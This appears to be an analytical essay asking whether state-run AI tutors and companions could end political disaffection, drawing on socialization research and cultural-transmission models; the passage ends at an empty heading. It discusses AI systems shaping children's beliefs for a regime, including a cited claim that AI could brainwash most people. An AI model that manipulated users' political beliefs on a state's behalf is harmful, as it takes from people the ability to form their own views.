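# Passing a regime's ideology to each new generation through AI tutors and companions

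## What is the claim that AI could end political disaffection?

Political socialization is the process by which people, mostly when young, acquire political values, loyalties and habits. In every country, parents, teachers, friends, churches and governments take part in it. Authoritarian governments tend to go furthest, and many have used schools, youth organizations and media for indoctrination, a deliberate effort to bring citizens' values into line with the regime's.

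The effort never ends, because each new generation has to be persuaded from the beginning. A government can jail, exile or frighten its current opponents, but children are born without political opinions. A Russian aged eighteen at the revolution of 1917 would have been ninety-two when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. By then nearly all Soviet citizens, including officials, had grown up under Communist Party rule. The Party had educated them in its schools, but this did not prevent the Soviet Union's collapse.

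Some writers now suspect that AI could end political disaffection, meaning a lack of belief in the regime's claim to rule. The disaffected include people who shrug and stay out of politics as well as those who join the opposition. An AI tutor is a conversational system that teaches a pupil, adapts to that pupil and keeps a record of progress. An AI companion, in an app or a toy, offers its user an ongoing personal relationship. Both may be part of a curated information environment, in which one authority decides what a person's search tools, feeds and AI systems will and will not say. The question is whether anyone would still grow up disaffected if a state ran all of this for every child, from the first talking toy to the last exam.

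### The argument in four premises

None of the authors discussed below makes the whole argument. Assembled from their parts, it runs as follows.

1. Regimes have weakened partly because later generations stopped believing in them. (See "Why did people raised under indoctrination stop believing?" and "Does the replacement of generations change regimes?")
2. What a generation believes depends on a limited set of influences. (See "How do children and adolescents acquire political values?" and "When does dissent die out from one generation to the next?")
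3. AI could let a state control those influences, or outcompete the ones it cannot control. (See "What does outside information do to young people in closed societies?", "What can AI tutors and companions do that older methods could not?" and, for what governments such as China's already do, "How are states using AI in ideological and patriotic education?")
4. The effect would be deep and lasting enough that disaffection does not arise. (See "How much have state schools and youth organizations changed beliefs?", "How far does conversation with AI change what people believe?" and "Which causes of disaffection could AI remove?")

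The conclusion concerns only disaffection and does not imply that a regime would survive. Regimes also fall to palace coups, and a country full of true believers can still lose a war to a foreign army. This is why premise 1 includes the word "partly".

Premise 2 depends heavily on what counts as an influence. If only messages count, such as lessons, broadcasts and what a grandmother says at dinner, a state might hope to manage all of them. But people are also influenced by experiences that the ministry of education did not design, such as queuing for food.

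Work by the political scientists Neundorf and Pop-Eleches (2020), *Dictators and Their Subjects*, partly supports premise 3. They expect citizens who encounter only the regime's worldview, in class and in the media, to adopt it as their own. But they add that no regime fully controls what people learn, since families, peers and organizations such as churches compete with it. Someone who believes premise 3 is in effect betting that regimes lacked full control because their old tools were inadequate.

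The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least evidence to support it. Research on how AI changes people's beliefs is recent, involves mostly adults, and covers weeks or months, while the premise is about children over decades.

### Leaders who lose faith

The history behind premise 1 comes largely from *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan examines totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature as well as stay in power. The main examples did not last long, and he asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident.

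He concluded that the fall or reform of totalitarian regimes was mostly an accident. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. The difference was the person in charge. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of its slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping reduced the role of Maoist ideology in daily life and allowed markets. In 1985 the Politburo chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of his control.

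Caplan thinks successors probably believed less than founders because freer and richer countries existed next door. News of the difference leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see it for themselves. A regime can shut the border to prevent these demoralizing comparisons, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops borrowing ideas and falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. It would no longer face this tradeoff if there were no free country left to compare with, which is why Caplan's greatest political worry is world government.

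This supports premise 1 less than it first appears to, because Caplan is writing about leaders. He denies that popular discontent brought these systems down, and he thinks the Soviet Union after Stalin showed that a state can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees the real threat as "closet sceptics within the party". He thinks better surveillance would do little to expose them, so he looks to other technologies: brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening, and even state orphanages for children bred to be loyal. He does not list teaching by machine. In his account, officials lose their faith by looking abroad as adults. Gorbachev, for example, did all his schooling under Stalin. If Caplan is right about the history, an AI tutor would matter to a regime's survival mainly through the few pupils who will one day run the party, and it would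 have to give them a faith strong enough to last after they have seen other countries.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours thought the risk much lower, and a later version of the profile put it below 1%, using a calculation it described as highly simplified. These are guesses, as Caplan admits about his own. They are also about world government, and nobody has put a comparable number on the end of disaffection.

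### From mortal rulers to designed citizens

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) generalizes Caplan's point. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It lists ageing and death among the things that have kept governments from lasting, along with foreign intervention, internal rebellion and technologies that favour new values. When an authoritarian ruler dies, the successor may see things differently, and in a democracy the electorate's views drift as new generations replace old ones.

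They are unsure how much this matters. In response to Caplan, they cite researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. So small an increase counts against the view that mortality is what ends dictatorships, although the estimate measures how long individual rulers last, not what their subjects believe.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest remedies that do not involve schools. Medicine might end ageing, or AGI systems that do not age or die might hold the important posts. They also describe a regime that replaces its soldiers and officials with AI loyal to its goals, leaving no human supporters whose defection could bring it down. Such a regime could survive even if people hated it. The AI tutor is supposed to prevent disaffection, but a government whose automated police made disaffection harmless might not bother much with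 the tutor.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses fixing beliefs in advance more directly. It lists ways a group could "lock in" its values, meaning make them persist for a very long time, including technology for shaping preferences, even those of future generations. Its example is a religious adherent who uses neuroscience, psychology or a brain-computer interface to become almost impossible to dissuade. "They could modify their children's beliefs, too", the paper adds. That sentence is about a parent with a device that does not yet exist. Applying it to a government ministry with a chatbot would take further argument, which the paper does not supply.

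Writing alone in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill goes further. He argues that history has kept changing partly because children do not inherit their parents' values, and that advanced AI could end this source of change. He thinks a future dictatorship's population is much more likely to endorse its ruler, "because they will have been designed to do so", than to contain the many secret opponents people tend to imagine. A ruler who was certain that nobody would ever rebel would not need to watch the population. MacAskill also sees a danger without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new people considering old questions afresh, a society that designs its successors could accidentally freeze its present morality.

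MacAskill's claim is the strongest of those discussed here. But most of the beings he has in mind are AIs, whose preferences a developer would choose. He says only that sufficiently advanced technology would probably allow the same for human children. An AI tutor cannot choose a pupil's preferences that way and can only persuade, as teachers always have, though with more patience and better records.

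Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to connecting the two. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he takes the hold that chatbots already have on some users, including those who fall into delusions or romantic attachments, as a sign of what stronger systems could do. He thinks an AI agent that knew someone for years and used that knowledge to shape all of their opinions would be dramatically more powerful than TikTok as a propaganda channel. He believes such systems could essentially brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. His argument combines premises 3 and 4, with a focus on companions. He is well placed to make this forecast, but it concerns systems much more capable than those he had seen, and his question mark suggests he is unsure whether it would hold for most people.

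### Belief, indifference, rejection and lip service

Neundorf and Pop-Eleches distinguish three outcomes of indoctrination. In internalization, people sincerely adopt the regime's values. In disengagement, they turn away from politics, and their attitudes have no particular relation to the official line. In rejection, they embrace the opposite of what the regime taught them.

There is evidence that some people reject a regime's ideology. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches report work by Elias Dinas and Ksenia Northmore-Ball, who found that people in countries with a recent right-wing dictatorship leaned left afterwards, and that rejection was stronger where repression was heavier, whether the dictatorship was left-wing or right-wing. There is also evidence of internalization, as people who spent their formative years under authoritarian rule show more nostalgia for it and weaker support for democracy.

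Outward compliance means acting and speaking as the regime requires without believing in it. Indifferent and hostile people can both comply, and from outside they look much like sincere believers. Gorbachev and his colleagues presumably applauded the same speeches, whatever each of them believed. Caplan observes that many people joined totalitarian parties for the economic benefits of membership.

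An AI tutor makes it harder to tell belief from compliance, because pupils who know it records their answers have every reason to learn which ones score well. A school system could report near-perfect scores in patriotism and have measured only compliance. An AI companion that a child talks to freely might give a more accurate picture of what the child believes, at least until the child learns that other people are monitoring the conversations.

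The claim counts disengagement as a form of disaffection, so a government that had produced only apathy would not have ended disaffection. People would have to believe in the regime's ideology, which is more than many rulers would demand.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim has a strong version, that disaffection never arises, and a weak version, that it becomes rarer or takes longer to appear. People easily switch from one to the other, but the two versions require very different evidence.

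Read literally, the strong claim that AI could end political disaffection is almost certainly false of any method that relies on persuasion. In a country with ten million births a year, a tutor that succeeded for life with 99.9% of pupils would still leave ten thousand unbelievers a year, or half a million over fifty years. Whether half a million people matter depends on who they are and whether they can find one another. The version worth discussing is that unbelievers would become too few and too scattered to have any political effect.

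The weak claim may matter more in practice. If each change of leader has a 10% chance of putting one of Caplan's closet sceptics in charge, independently of what happened before, the regime will wait ten successions for a reformer on average. At 1%, the average wait is a hundred successions. With one succession a decade, the first wait is a century and the second is a millennium. These figures are invented, and no real probability would hold steady for a thousand years, but a regime can still gain a great deal of time from a method that leaves some sceptics in place.

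Studies of schooling and persuasion mostly measure averages, such as how much a new textbook or a conversation changed the typical person's views. An average can directly support the weak claim, but it is much less useful for the strong claim, which depends on the people whose views are hardest to change. Those people may not have changed their views at all, even when the average effect is large.

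## How do children and adolescents acquire political values?

Political influences reach a child in roughly this order: figures of authority, the opinions of parents, friends and teachers, and then the wars, recessions and elections of the child's youth. These make up the limited set of influences on which, according to Premise 2, a generation's beliefs depend. Researchers have measured most of them, mainly in the United States, and the results suggest that a person's politics would be hard to settle in primary school.

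### The president and the policeman

The best-known study of young children is David Easton and Jack Dennis's *Children in the Political System* (1969), based on questionnaires completed in the early 1960s by about 12,000 white American schoolchildren aged roughly seven to fourteen. The children liked their government before they understood what it was. The youngest saw it mainly as the president and the policeman, and thought well of both. Older children understood impersonal institutions such as Congress and voting, and had transferred some of their goodwill to them. Easton and Dennis thought this early affection builds "diffuse support", a loyalty to the political system that does not depend on getting what one wants from it. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches call such support the ultimate goal of indoctrination.

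If American seven-year-olds acquired this loyalty without a propaganda ministry, it must be fairly easy to produce, but it may not last. The children in the study were between about fifteen and twenty-three in 1970, when students at hundreds of American campuses went on strike over the Vietnam War. Bartels and Cramer (2026), in *The Politics of Social Change*, report that three-quarters of Americans in 1964 trusted the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time, and only a quarter did by 1980. Those figures cover adults of all ages, so they do not track Easton and Dennis's pupils, but an early fondness for the president did not prevent a national collapse of trust in government.

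This fondness for the president was not universal either. In *The Malevolent Leader*, Dean Jaros, Herbert Hirsch and Frederic Fleron (1968) found that children in a poor part of Appalachian Kentucky thought much less of him. The children may have been repeating what the adults around them said, or they may have noticed how those adults lived.

### What parents pass on

In 1965 Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi's team interviewed 1,669 final-year pupils at 97 American high schools and separately interviewed a parent of most of them. The separate interviews matter because teenagers often guess at their parents' politics and tend to assume their parents agree with them.

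Jennings and Niemi's *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968) reports how closely children's political views matched their parents' as a correlation, where 0 means a parent's answer does not help predict the child's and 1 means the two match perfectly. The correlation was 0.47 for party allegiance, 0.34 for whether the federal government should integrate schools, and 0.29 for prayer in schools. On more abstract questions of liberty it was close to zero, at 0.13 for letting an elected communist take office and 0.05 for allowing speeches against religion. For cynicism about government, the item closest to disaffection, it was 0.12.

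Americans who distrusted their government mostly failed to pass that distrust on to their children. That might reassure a regime with many disaffected parents, but parents who trusted the government could not count on passing on their trust either.

Researchers went back to the class of 1965 in 1973, 1982 and 1997. By 1997 many of the former pupils had teenage or adult children, and the researchers questioned them too. In *Politics across Generations*, Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers (2009) used these interviews to compare two rounds of transmission in the same families, a generation apart. The pattern was much the same in both. Children resembled their parents most on party and on issues with a clear moral or religious charge, and least on vaguer attitudes. Transmission was stronger where parents often talked about politics and held steady views. The explanation is that children learn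 from cues, which are scarce when parents rarely mention a subject and contradictory when parents keep changing position. Children who had taken on their parents' views early also held them more steadily as young adults.

A machine that talked to a child every day and never contradicted itself would meet both conditions better than most parents do. But Elias Dinas (2014), in *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?*, found that children from politically talkative homes were more likely both to adopt their parents' party at first and to abandon it later. Children in such homes pick up an interest in politics along with their parents' opinions, and young people who follow politics run into more reasons to change their minds. A tutor that makes pupils care about politics may also make them pay attention to how the country is run, which is a problem for a regime that wants believers.

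These correlations overstate how much parents persuade. Parents and children also share a neighbourhood, an income, often a church, and half their genes.

### Friends and college

The strongest case of an institution overturning what parents taught comes from Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught in the 1930s. Most of the students came from prosperous Republican families, while most of the teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, compared with only 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

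Newcomb thought the teachers mattered less than the other students. The most admired women on campus were liberal, so newcomers who wanted to belong had a reason to become liberal too. Those who stayed conservative tended to be isolated at the college or closely tied to home.

The change lasted, and Newcomb found most of the women still liberal around 1960. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb, covers a follow-up in 1984, when most of the women were in their late sixties. They preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan by about three to one, while other women of their age and education preferred Reagan by a similar margin.

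The Bennington study is a natural starting point for the argument that a controlled environment can change people for life, though it covered only a few hundred students who chose to go there and had no control group. It would also be hard to copy, for two reasons. The pressure came from friends whose approval the students wanted, and nobody had appointed those friends. The women also helped to preserve their own views, because many married men and made friends who shared them. Those who drifted back towards conservatism were more likely to have conservative husbands. An AI companion can offer approval at any hour, but it is harder to see how it could give a teenager standing among other teenagers.

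### When views settle

There are three competing accounts of when people form their political values. Under lifelong persistence, people keep what they learn as children. Under lifelong openness, they can change about equally easily at any age. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, attitudes form most easily from roughly the mid-teens to the mid-twenties and then settle. A regime that believed in lifelong persistence would spend its money on primary schools, while one that believed in lifelong openness would have to keep spending on people of every age.

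Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times between 1956 and 1980, and separated real changes of mind from careless or random answers. Political attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults and much more stable in every older group, but stability did not keep increasing with age after that. *How are an individual’s political values formed?* (2026), a review of this research, finds "a reasonable level of support" for the impressionable years hypothesis in their results. The surveys included only people of voting age, so they could not show how stable attitudes are before then.

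Young adults might also change their political views more than older people do simply because more happens to them, as they leave home, find work and marry. Dinas tested this explanation in *Opening "Openness to Change"* using the Watergate scandal, which reached Americans of every age at once. Even with the same exposure, younger Americans reacted more.

Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, estimated how much events count at each age. They had to get round an old statistical problem. A voter's birth year is the survey year minus the voter's age, so an analyst who knows any two of these knows the third, and no amount of data can separate their effects without a further assumption. Ghitza and colleagues measured the political climate directly instead, using presidential approval ratings since 1937. In simplified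 form, a voter's lasting partisan leaning at age *a* is a running total:

leaning = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₐxₐ

Here x₁ is the political climate when the voter was one year old, x₂ the climate at two, and so on. Each climate score is the president's approval rating minus 50, with the sign reversed for Democrats. Eisenhower's 71% in 1960 therefore counts as +21 for the Republicans, and Kennedy's 88% in 1961 as −38. The model estimates the weights w₁, w₂ and so on from 215,693 survey responses. The respondents were all adults, but a 45-year-old who answered in 2012 was 14 in 1981, so the model can use that person's vote to estimate how much Reagan's first year still mattered three decades later.

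The influence of political events on party preference is close to zero in infancy and peaks between the ages of 14 and 24. At about 18, it is nearly three times as large as later in life. A generation's preferred party is more or less fixed by 40, though events keep a little influence until about 60. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were consistently five to ten points more Democratic than those born in 1968, who came of age under Carter, Reagan and the first Bush.

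The estimate counts against lifelong persistence, since a programme that ended at twelve would stop just as the weights were rising. But it concerns the choice between two legal parties. People who were teenagers under Kennedy and those who were teenagers under Reagan mostly accepted the same constitution, so the model does not measure how easily an 18-year-old would adopt or abandon belief in a whole system of government. It is also based on how the public judged events as they happened, and no school curriculum contained those events.

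Some attitudes settle earlier than others. Henry and Sears (2009) found that symbolic racism, a blend of hostility to black Americans and the belief that they violate values such as hard work, was largely formed by voting age, though it continued to harden afterwards. It may be easier to teach children prejudice against a group than a view of the government's record.

### How little adults change

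Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of what happens when a survey puts the same question to the same adult again and again. In the first, people update. Today's answer is the last answer plus something new:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In the second, each person has a settled disposition, U, and today's answer is that disposition plus a passing disturbance:

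yₜ = U + vₜ

If people update their views, their most recent answer should predict their next one better than an older answer does. If they have settled dispositions, both answers should predict it equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. When asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes were noise, about half, or 129, would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference suggests that about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, really changed their minds. About 40% of the questions showed no lasting change, and no question showed it in more than 5% of people. People up to 30 still made some lasting changes in their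 general trust in others and their political outlook, but the method detected none in older people.

Adults did, however, revise their views on gay rights, which had become a prominent issue on which political leaders were changing their positions. Changes in joining a party or going to church were also more likely to last than changes in private opinion, presumably because other people and institutions help to sustain them.

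Not everyone accepts that adults' views are settled. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) followed people for longer, in some cases for decades, and found lasting change on most questions. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this change was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. At that pace, a person would move less than a third of a standard deviation in forty years. Edelmann and Kiley's team also analyzed 609 questions from five countries and found that change during the surveys accounted, on average, for less than a tenth of the stable differences between adults. They infer that most of the rest dates from childhood, adolescence and early adulthood. Most existing surveys start too late to check this, so they call for more long-running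 surveys of young people.

Stable adult attitudes can help or hurt a regime, because someone who is loyal or bitter at 25 will probably still be so at 50. Kiley and Vaisey's method compares people with one another, so it would not detect updating if the whole population moved in the same direction at once, as it might after a lost war or a currency collapse. Their finding that adults seldom change comes from fairly ordinary years (the 2008 financial crisis included), and it does not show that political beliefs formed in youth would survive a disaster.

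### Twins, and what happens after leaving home

Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so comparing them gives a rough way to separate inheritance from upbringing. *ACE in the Hole* sets out the standard arithmetic. If r(MZ) is the correlation between identical twins on some attitude and r(DZ) the correlation between fraternal twins, then

- the genetic share is 2 × (r(MZ) − r(DZ)),
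- the share from the environment that twins have in common, such as their home, is 2 × r(DZ) − r(MZ),
- the remainder, from separate experiences and error, is 1 − r(MZ).

If the correlation is 0.6 for both identical and fraternal twins, the genetic share is zero and the shared environment explains 60% of the differences between people. If the fraternal correlation is instead 0.4, the genetic share is 40% and the shared environment explains 20%.

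Peter Hatemi and colleagues found in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes* (2009) that the family and other shared surroundings accounted for much of the difference in political attitudes among children and adolescents. They detected no genetic influence at those ages. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life. Parents' views seem to mask differences in temperament until children move out.

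The standard objection is that people treat identical twins more alike, which may make them more similar and would inflate the genetic share. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations and found little support for them. Genes also don't fix a person's politics for life. According to PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, a study that followed twins for ten years found that both genes and environment kept ideology stable, but changes came mainly from environment.

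Parents have years of daily contact and a child's affection, yet a good part of their influence fades when the child moves out. This should discourage anyone hoping to fix adult views in childhood. A sixteen-year-old's answers to a loyalty test may be a poor guide to the same person's views at twenty-six. A state's influence might last longer than a parent's, however, because people can keep using an AI companion on their phone after they leave home. No twin study has examined an influence that continues in this way.

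A genetic share does not set a limit on indoctrination, though, because it describes only differences between people in one population at one time. The average can still move, much as whole populations have grown taller while height remained highly heritable. If every child had the same tutor, differences due to schooling would shrink, and the genetic share of the remaining differences would rise. A regime might therefore shift the typical citizen a long way and still face some people whose temperament inclines them to doubt. This counts against the strong claim, that disaffection never arises, much more than against the weak claim, that it becomes rarer.

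### Rival influences

Neundorf and Pop-Eleches bring these influences together in a framework they call competing socialization. The regime works from above, through schools and the media. Associations such as churches, unions and parties stand between the regime and the individual, and family and friends are closest. What matters is whether they pull in the same direction. A pupil who hears the official line in class, at the youth club and at dinner should absorb it deeply and later resist information that contradicts it. If a priest or a grandmother disputes the lesson, the belief should be weaker from the start and easier to dislodge. (Economists have turned the contest between family and society into a mathematical model, which "When does dissent die out from one generation to the next?" explains.)

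Evidence from communist Europe offers some support. The Catholic Church in Poland gave people an alternative education and ideology. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches also cite work by Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker, who found that communism influenced women less than men. Women's higher church attendance may explain the difference, but their lower rates of employment, party membership and army service did not. Support for the welfare state also outlasted communism better than support for equality between the sexes did. One possible reason is that regimes promoted welfare more consistently. Another is that churches and traditional families resisted the message about women, while the message about welfare met little resistance.

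The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can say that the influences reinforced one another when indoctrination works, or that a rival influence undercut it when it fails. To predict anything, they have to measure the strength of each influence beforehand, and Neundorf and Pop-Eleches concede that family and friends are the least understood and least tested. Even so, the framework clarifies what would be new about an AI companion. Dictatorships have usually had strong influence at school but weak influence at home, and a companion would give the state a voice among the people closest to the child.

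It is uncertain how much of this applies to dictatorships, because nearly all the measurements come from democracies and most come from a single country. Even within that country, the findings vary between groups. Ghitza and colleagues found that youthful events influenced voting less than half as strongly among minority voters as among white ones. In Algeria, Mark Tessler, Carrie Konold and Megan Reif (2004) looked for lasting effects of the political circumstances of people's youth and found no strong ones in most generations. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches note that people raised under dictatorship do not everywhere support democracy less, since Africans who grew up under autocracy were more favourable to democracy than younger Africans. They also cite evidence that communist socialization continued in adulthood and may even have grown stronger, which fits the theory of lifelong openness better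 than that of impressionable years. The effects of authoritarian schooling itself are better documented than these questions of timing, and are covered in "How much have state schools and youth organizations changed beliefs?"

The American figures for parents may be the least applicable to dictatorships. They come from homes where people could argue about politics without fear, and passing on political views depended on frequent, consistent talk. Parents in a dictatorship often keep quiet in front of a young child who might repeat a remark at school. If they knew a toy or an AI tutor was listening, they would have more reason to keep quiet, and the child might never hear the family's doubts.

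## When does dissent die out from one generation to the next?

A child whose parents never voice their doubts can still pick up doubts from a classmate or a teacher, so whether dissent survives depends on everyone the child learns from. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman set out the standard categories of cultural transmission in 1981. Transmission is vertical when children learn from their parents, horizontal when people of the same generation learn from one another, and oblique when children learn from unrelated adults, such as teachers, priests and newsreaders. An AI tutor fits best under oblique transmission, though it belongs to no generation.

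Cultures stay fairly static when parents do most of the teaching and change faster when one person can teach many, as *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* recounts Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's example of Italian families, which became smaller over time. If daughters had learned only from their mothers, women with many children would have passed on their preference for large families most often, and families would not have shrunk, so women must also have learned from friends and from other women of their mothers' age. Modern societies have made oblique teaching, in which children learn from adults other than their parents, a full-time occupation, as *When to retire* (2026) notes.

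### Parents first, then everyone else

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's simplest model divides a population into two types, here believers in the regime and dissenters. Every parent has one child. A believing parent passes on belief with probability d_R (R for regime), and a dissenting parent passes on dissent with probability d_D. A child whose parent fails copies an adult picked at random. If q is the share of adults who believe, then

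- a believer's child grows up believing with probability d_R + (1 − d_R)q,
- a dissenter's child grows up believing with probability (1 − d_D)q.

Weighting these by the shares of believing and dissenting parents gives the share of believers in the next generation:

q_next = q[d_R + (1 − d_R)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_D)q

This simplifies to

q_next = q + q(1 − q)(d_R − d_D)

The direction of change depends only on which parents succeed more often. Suppose 80% of adults believe, dissenting parents succeed 70% of the time, and believing parents, who perhaps leave politics to the school, succeed 30% of the time. In the next generation 73.6% believe, and the decline continues until almost nobody does. If believing parents succeeded more often, dissent would die out instead. The two types can coexist permanently only if their success rates, d_R and d_D, are exactly equal. Bisin and Verdier (2011), in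 *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, object that this can hardly explain why so many minorities have lasted, from the Basques to Orthodox Jews in America.

### Adding a state AI

An extension of the model gives every child an AI tutor that always teaches belief. If a parent has not settled what the child believes, the child copies the AI with probability s and otherwise copies a random adult, as before. This extension is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result, but *Resisting Education*, by Carvalho, Koyama and Williams, uses a similar structure with a school in place of the AI.

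Let x be the share of dissenters, so that x = 1 − q. A child can become a dissenter by learning it from a dissenting parent, or by being undecided, escaping the AI and copying a dissenter. Adding the two gives

x_next = λx + (1 − s)(d_R − d_D)x², where λ = d_D + (1 − d_R)(1 − s)

While dissent is rare, x² is tiny, so whether dissent grows or shrinks depends on λ. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, λ is the number of dissenters in the next generation for each one now. With d_D = 0.7 and d_R = 0.3, each dissenter produces an average of 0.7 dissenters in their own family and 0.7 × (1 − s) in other families.

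If the AI wins half of the undecided children (s = 0.5), λ is 1.05. Dissent grows when it is rare and settles at 25% of the population. Dissent dies out if λ is below 1, which requires

s > (d_D − d_R)/(1 − d_R)

Here that threshold is about 0.57, so the AI has to persuade somewhat more than half of the children whose parents left the question open. It does not have to persuade most children of dissenters.

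Dissent can still take a very long time to die out. At s = 0.6, λ is 0.98, and a small dissenting minority takes about 34 generations to halve. At s = 0.8, it takes four generations, or roughly a century. Even if the AI won over every undecided child, halving the minority would take two generations, because 70% of dissenters' children would still follow their parents.

A regime could also lower d_D, the rate at which dissenting parents succeed in passing on their views. If these parents fell silent because a toy might be listening, and d_D dropped to 0.5, the threshold for s would fall from 0.57 to 0.29. If d_D dropped to 0.3, the same as the rate for believers, any AI influence at all would eventually end dissent.

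Actual success rates may be lower still. When both kinds of parent succeed equally often, d in this model equals the correlation between parents and children. Jennings and Niemi found a correlation of 0.12 for cynicism about government, which would mean that parents pass on their view about one time in eight. That figure comes from the United States, and careless survey answers probably lower it. But if political distrust is anywhere near that hard to inherit, ordinary state schools should have eliminated it long ago. They have not, so something other than parents must keep producing dissenters.

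### Dissenters nobody taught

Some people raised as believers stop believing because of what happens to them (see "Why did people raised under indoctrination stop believing?"). Suppose this happens to 2% of would-be believers in each generation. Then

x_next = 0.02 + 0.98 × [λx + (1 − s)(d_R − d_D)x²]

The table shows where dissent settles in the long run, again with d_D = 0.7 and d_R = 0.3.

| Share of undecided children the AI wins (s) | Dissent if nobody is disillusioned | Dissent if 2% are disillusioned |
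|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 0% | 6% |

At s = 0.8, dissent settles near 11% instead of zero. The total is far above 2% because disillusioned people have children and talk to other people's children, so each generation's new dissenters add to the dissent that remains from earlier generations. Dissent also no longer disappears above a threshold. A better tutor lowers the level, but even a perfect one leaves 6%, and dissent reaches zero only if people stop having the experiences that make them lose faith.

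This result favours the weak claim over the strong one, but it depends heavily on the 2%, which is a guess. A regime that won a war or doubled incomes might produce fewer disillusioned believers, and one that caused a famine might produce many more.

### Why small minorities teach harder

So far we have assumed that parents are equally successful at passing on their views however common those views are. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier dropped that assumption in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), where parents choose how much effort to put into teaching their values. These parents love their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, so they want the children to share those values. A devout parent, for example, may be sorry to see a child succeed by becoming secular.

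Teaching takes time and money, and it makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the other view. For dissenting parents, the chance of that is q, the share of believers. If v_D measures how much they mind having a believing child, and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last, their best choice in the simplest version is

d_D = q × v_D

Believing parents put effort d_R = x × v_R into passing on their belief, where x is the share of dissenters in the population and v_R is how much believers mind having a child who dissents. Believers therefore try less as belief spreads, because their children are likely to pick it up from other people, while dissenters try harder as they become rarer. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution. Without an AI, the share of dissenters settles at v_D/(v_D + v_R) whenever the population starts with some of both groups.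 If believers mind having a child on the other side four times as much as dissenters do, 20% of the population remains dissenting.

Substitution makes it harder for the AI to end dissent. If dissenting parents respond to their shrinking numbers by raising d_D from 0.7 to 0.9, the threshold for s rises from about 0.57 to about 0.86. An AI at s = 0.8 would have ended dissent before this change, but now it leaves a third of the population dissenting, even if nobody becomes disillusioned. If believing parents also stop trying to pass on their beliefs, so that d_R falls to zero, the threshold rises to 0.9.

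In Carvalho and colleagues' model, parents respond to the school's message as well as to their neighbours. A stronger message makes a child left alone more likely to conform, so dissenting parents have more reason to counter it. Carvalho and colleagues call this "tuning out". In one of their examples, dissenting parents care intensely (v_D = 0.99) and believers hardly at all (v_R = 0.1). Belief settles at 9% of the population with a neutral school, 20% with a school that pushes as hard as possible, and 36% with one that adjusts its pressure to avoid provoking parents. The optimal pressure, s, is about 0.64. A ministry whose AI tutor pushed the regime's ideology as hard as possible could therefore end up with fewer believers than one that showed more restraint.

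They conclude that a government cannot eliminate the alternative trait through education, however hard it tries. Their equation for the change in shares supports this only if v_D is greater than s multiplied by the share of children who attend school. Otherwise, dissent cannot recover once nearly everyone believes. In the countries they discuss, s may well be low because schools compete with many other influences. But if every child had an AI tutor, s were 0.9 and parents' v_D were 0.8, dissent would not recover. The economics of resistance shows that families can resist a weak institution, but whether AI would make the institution strong is an open question.

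### Do parents really behave this way?

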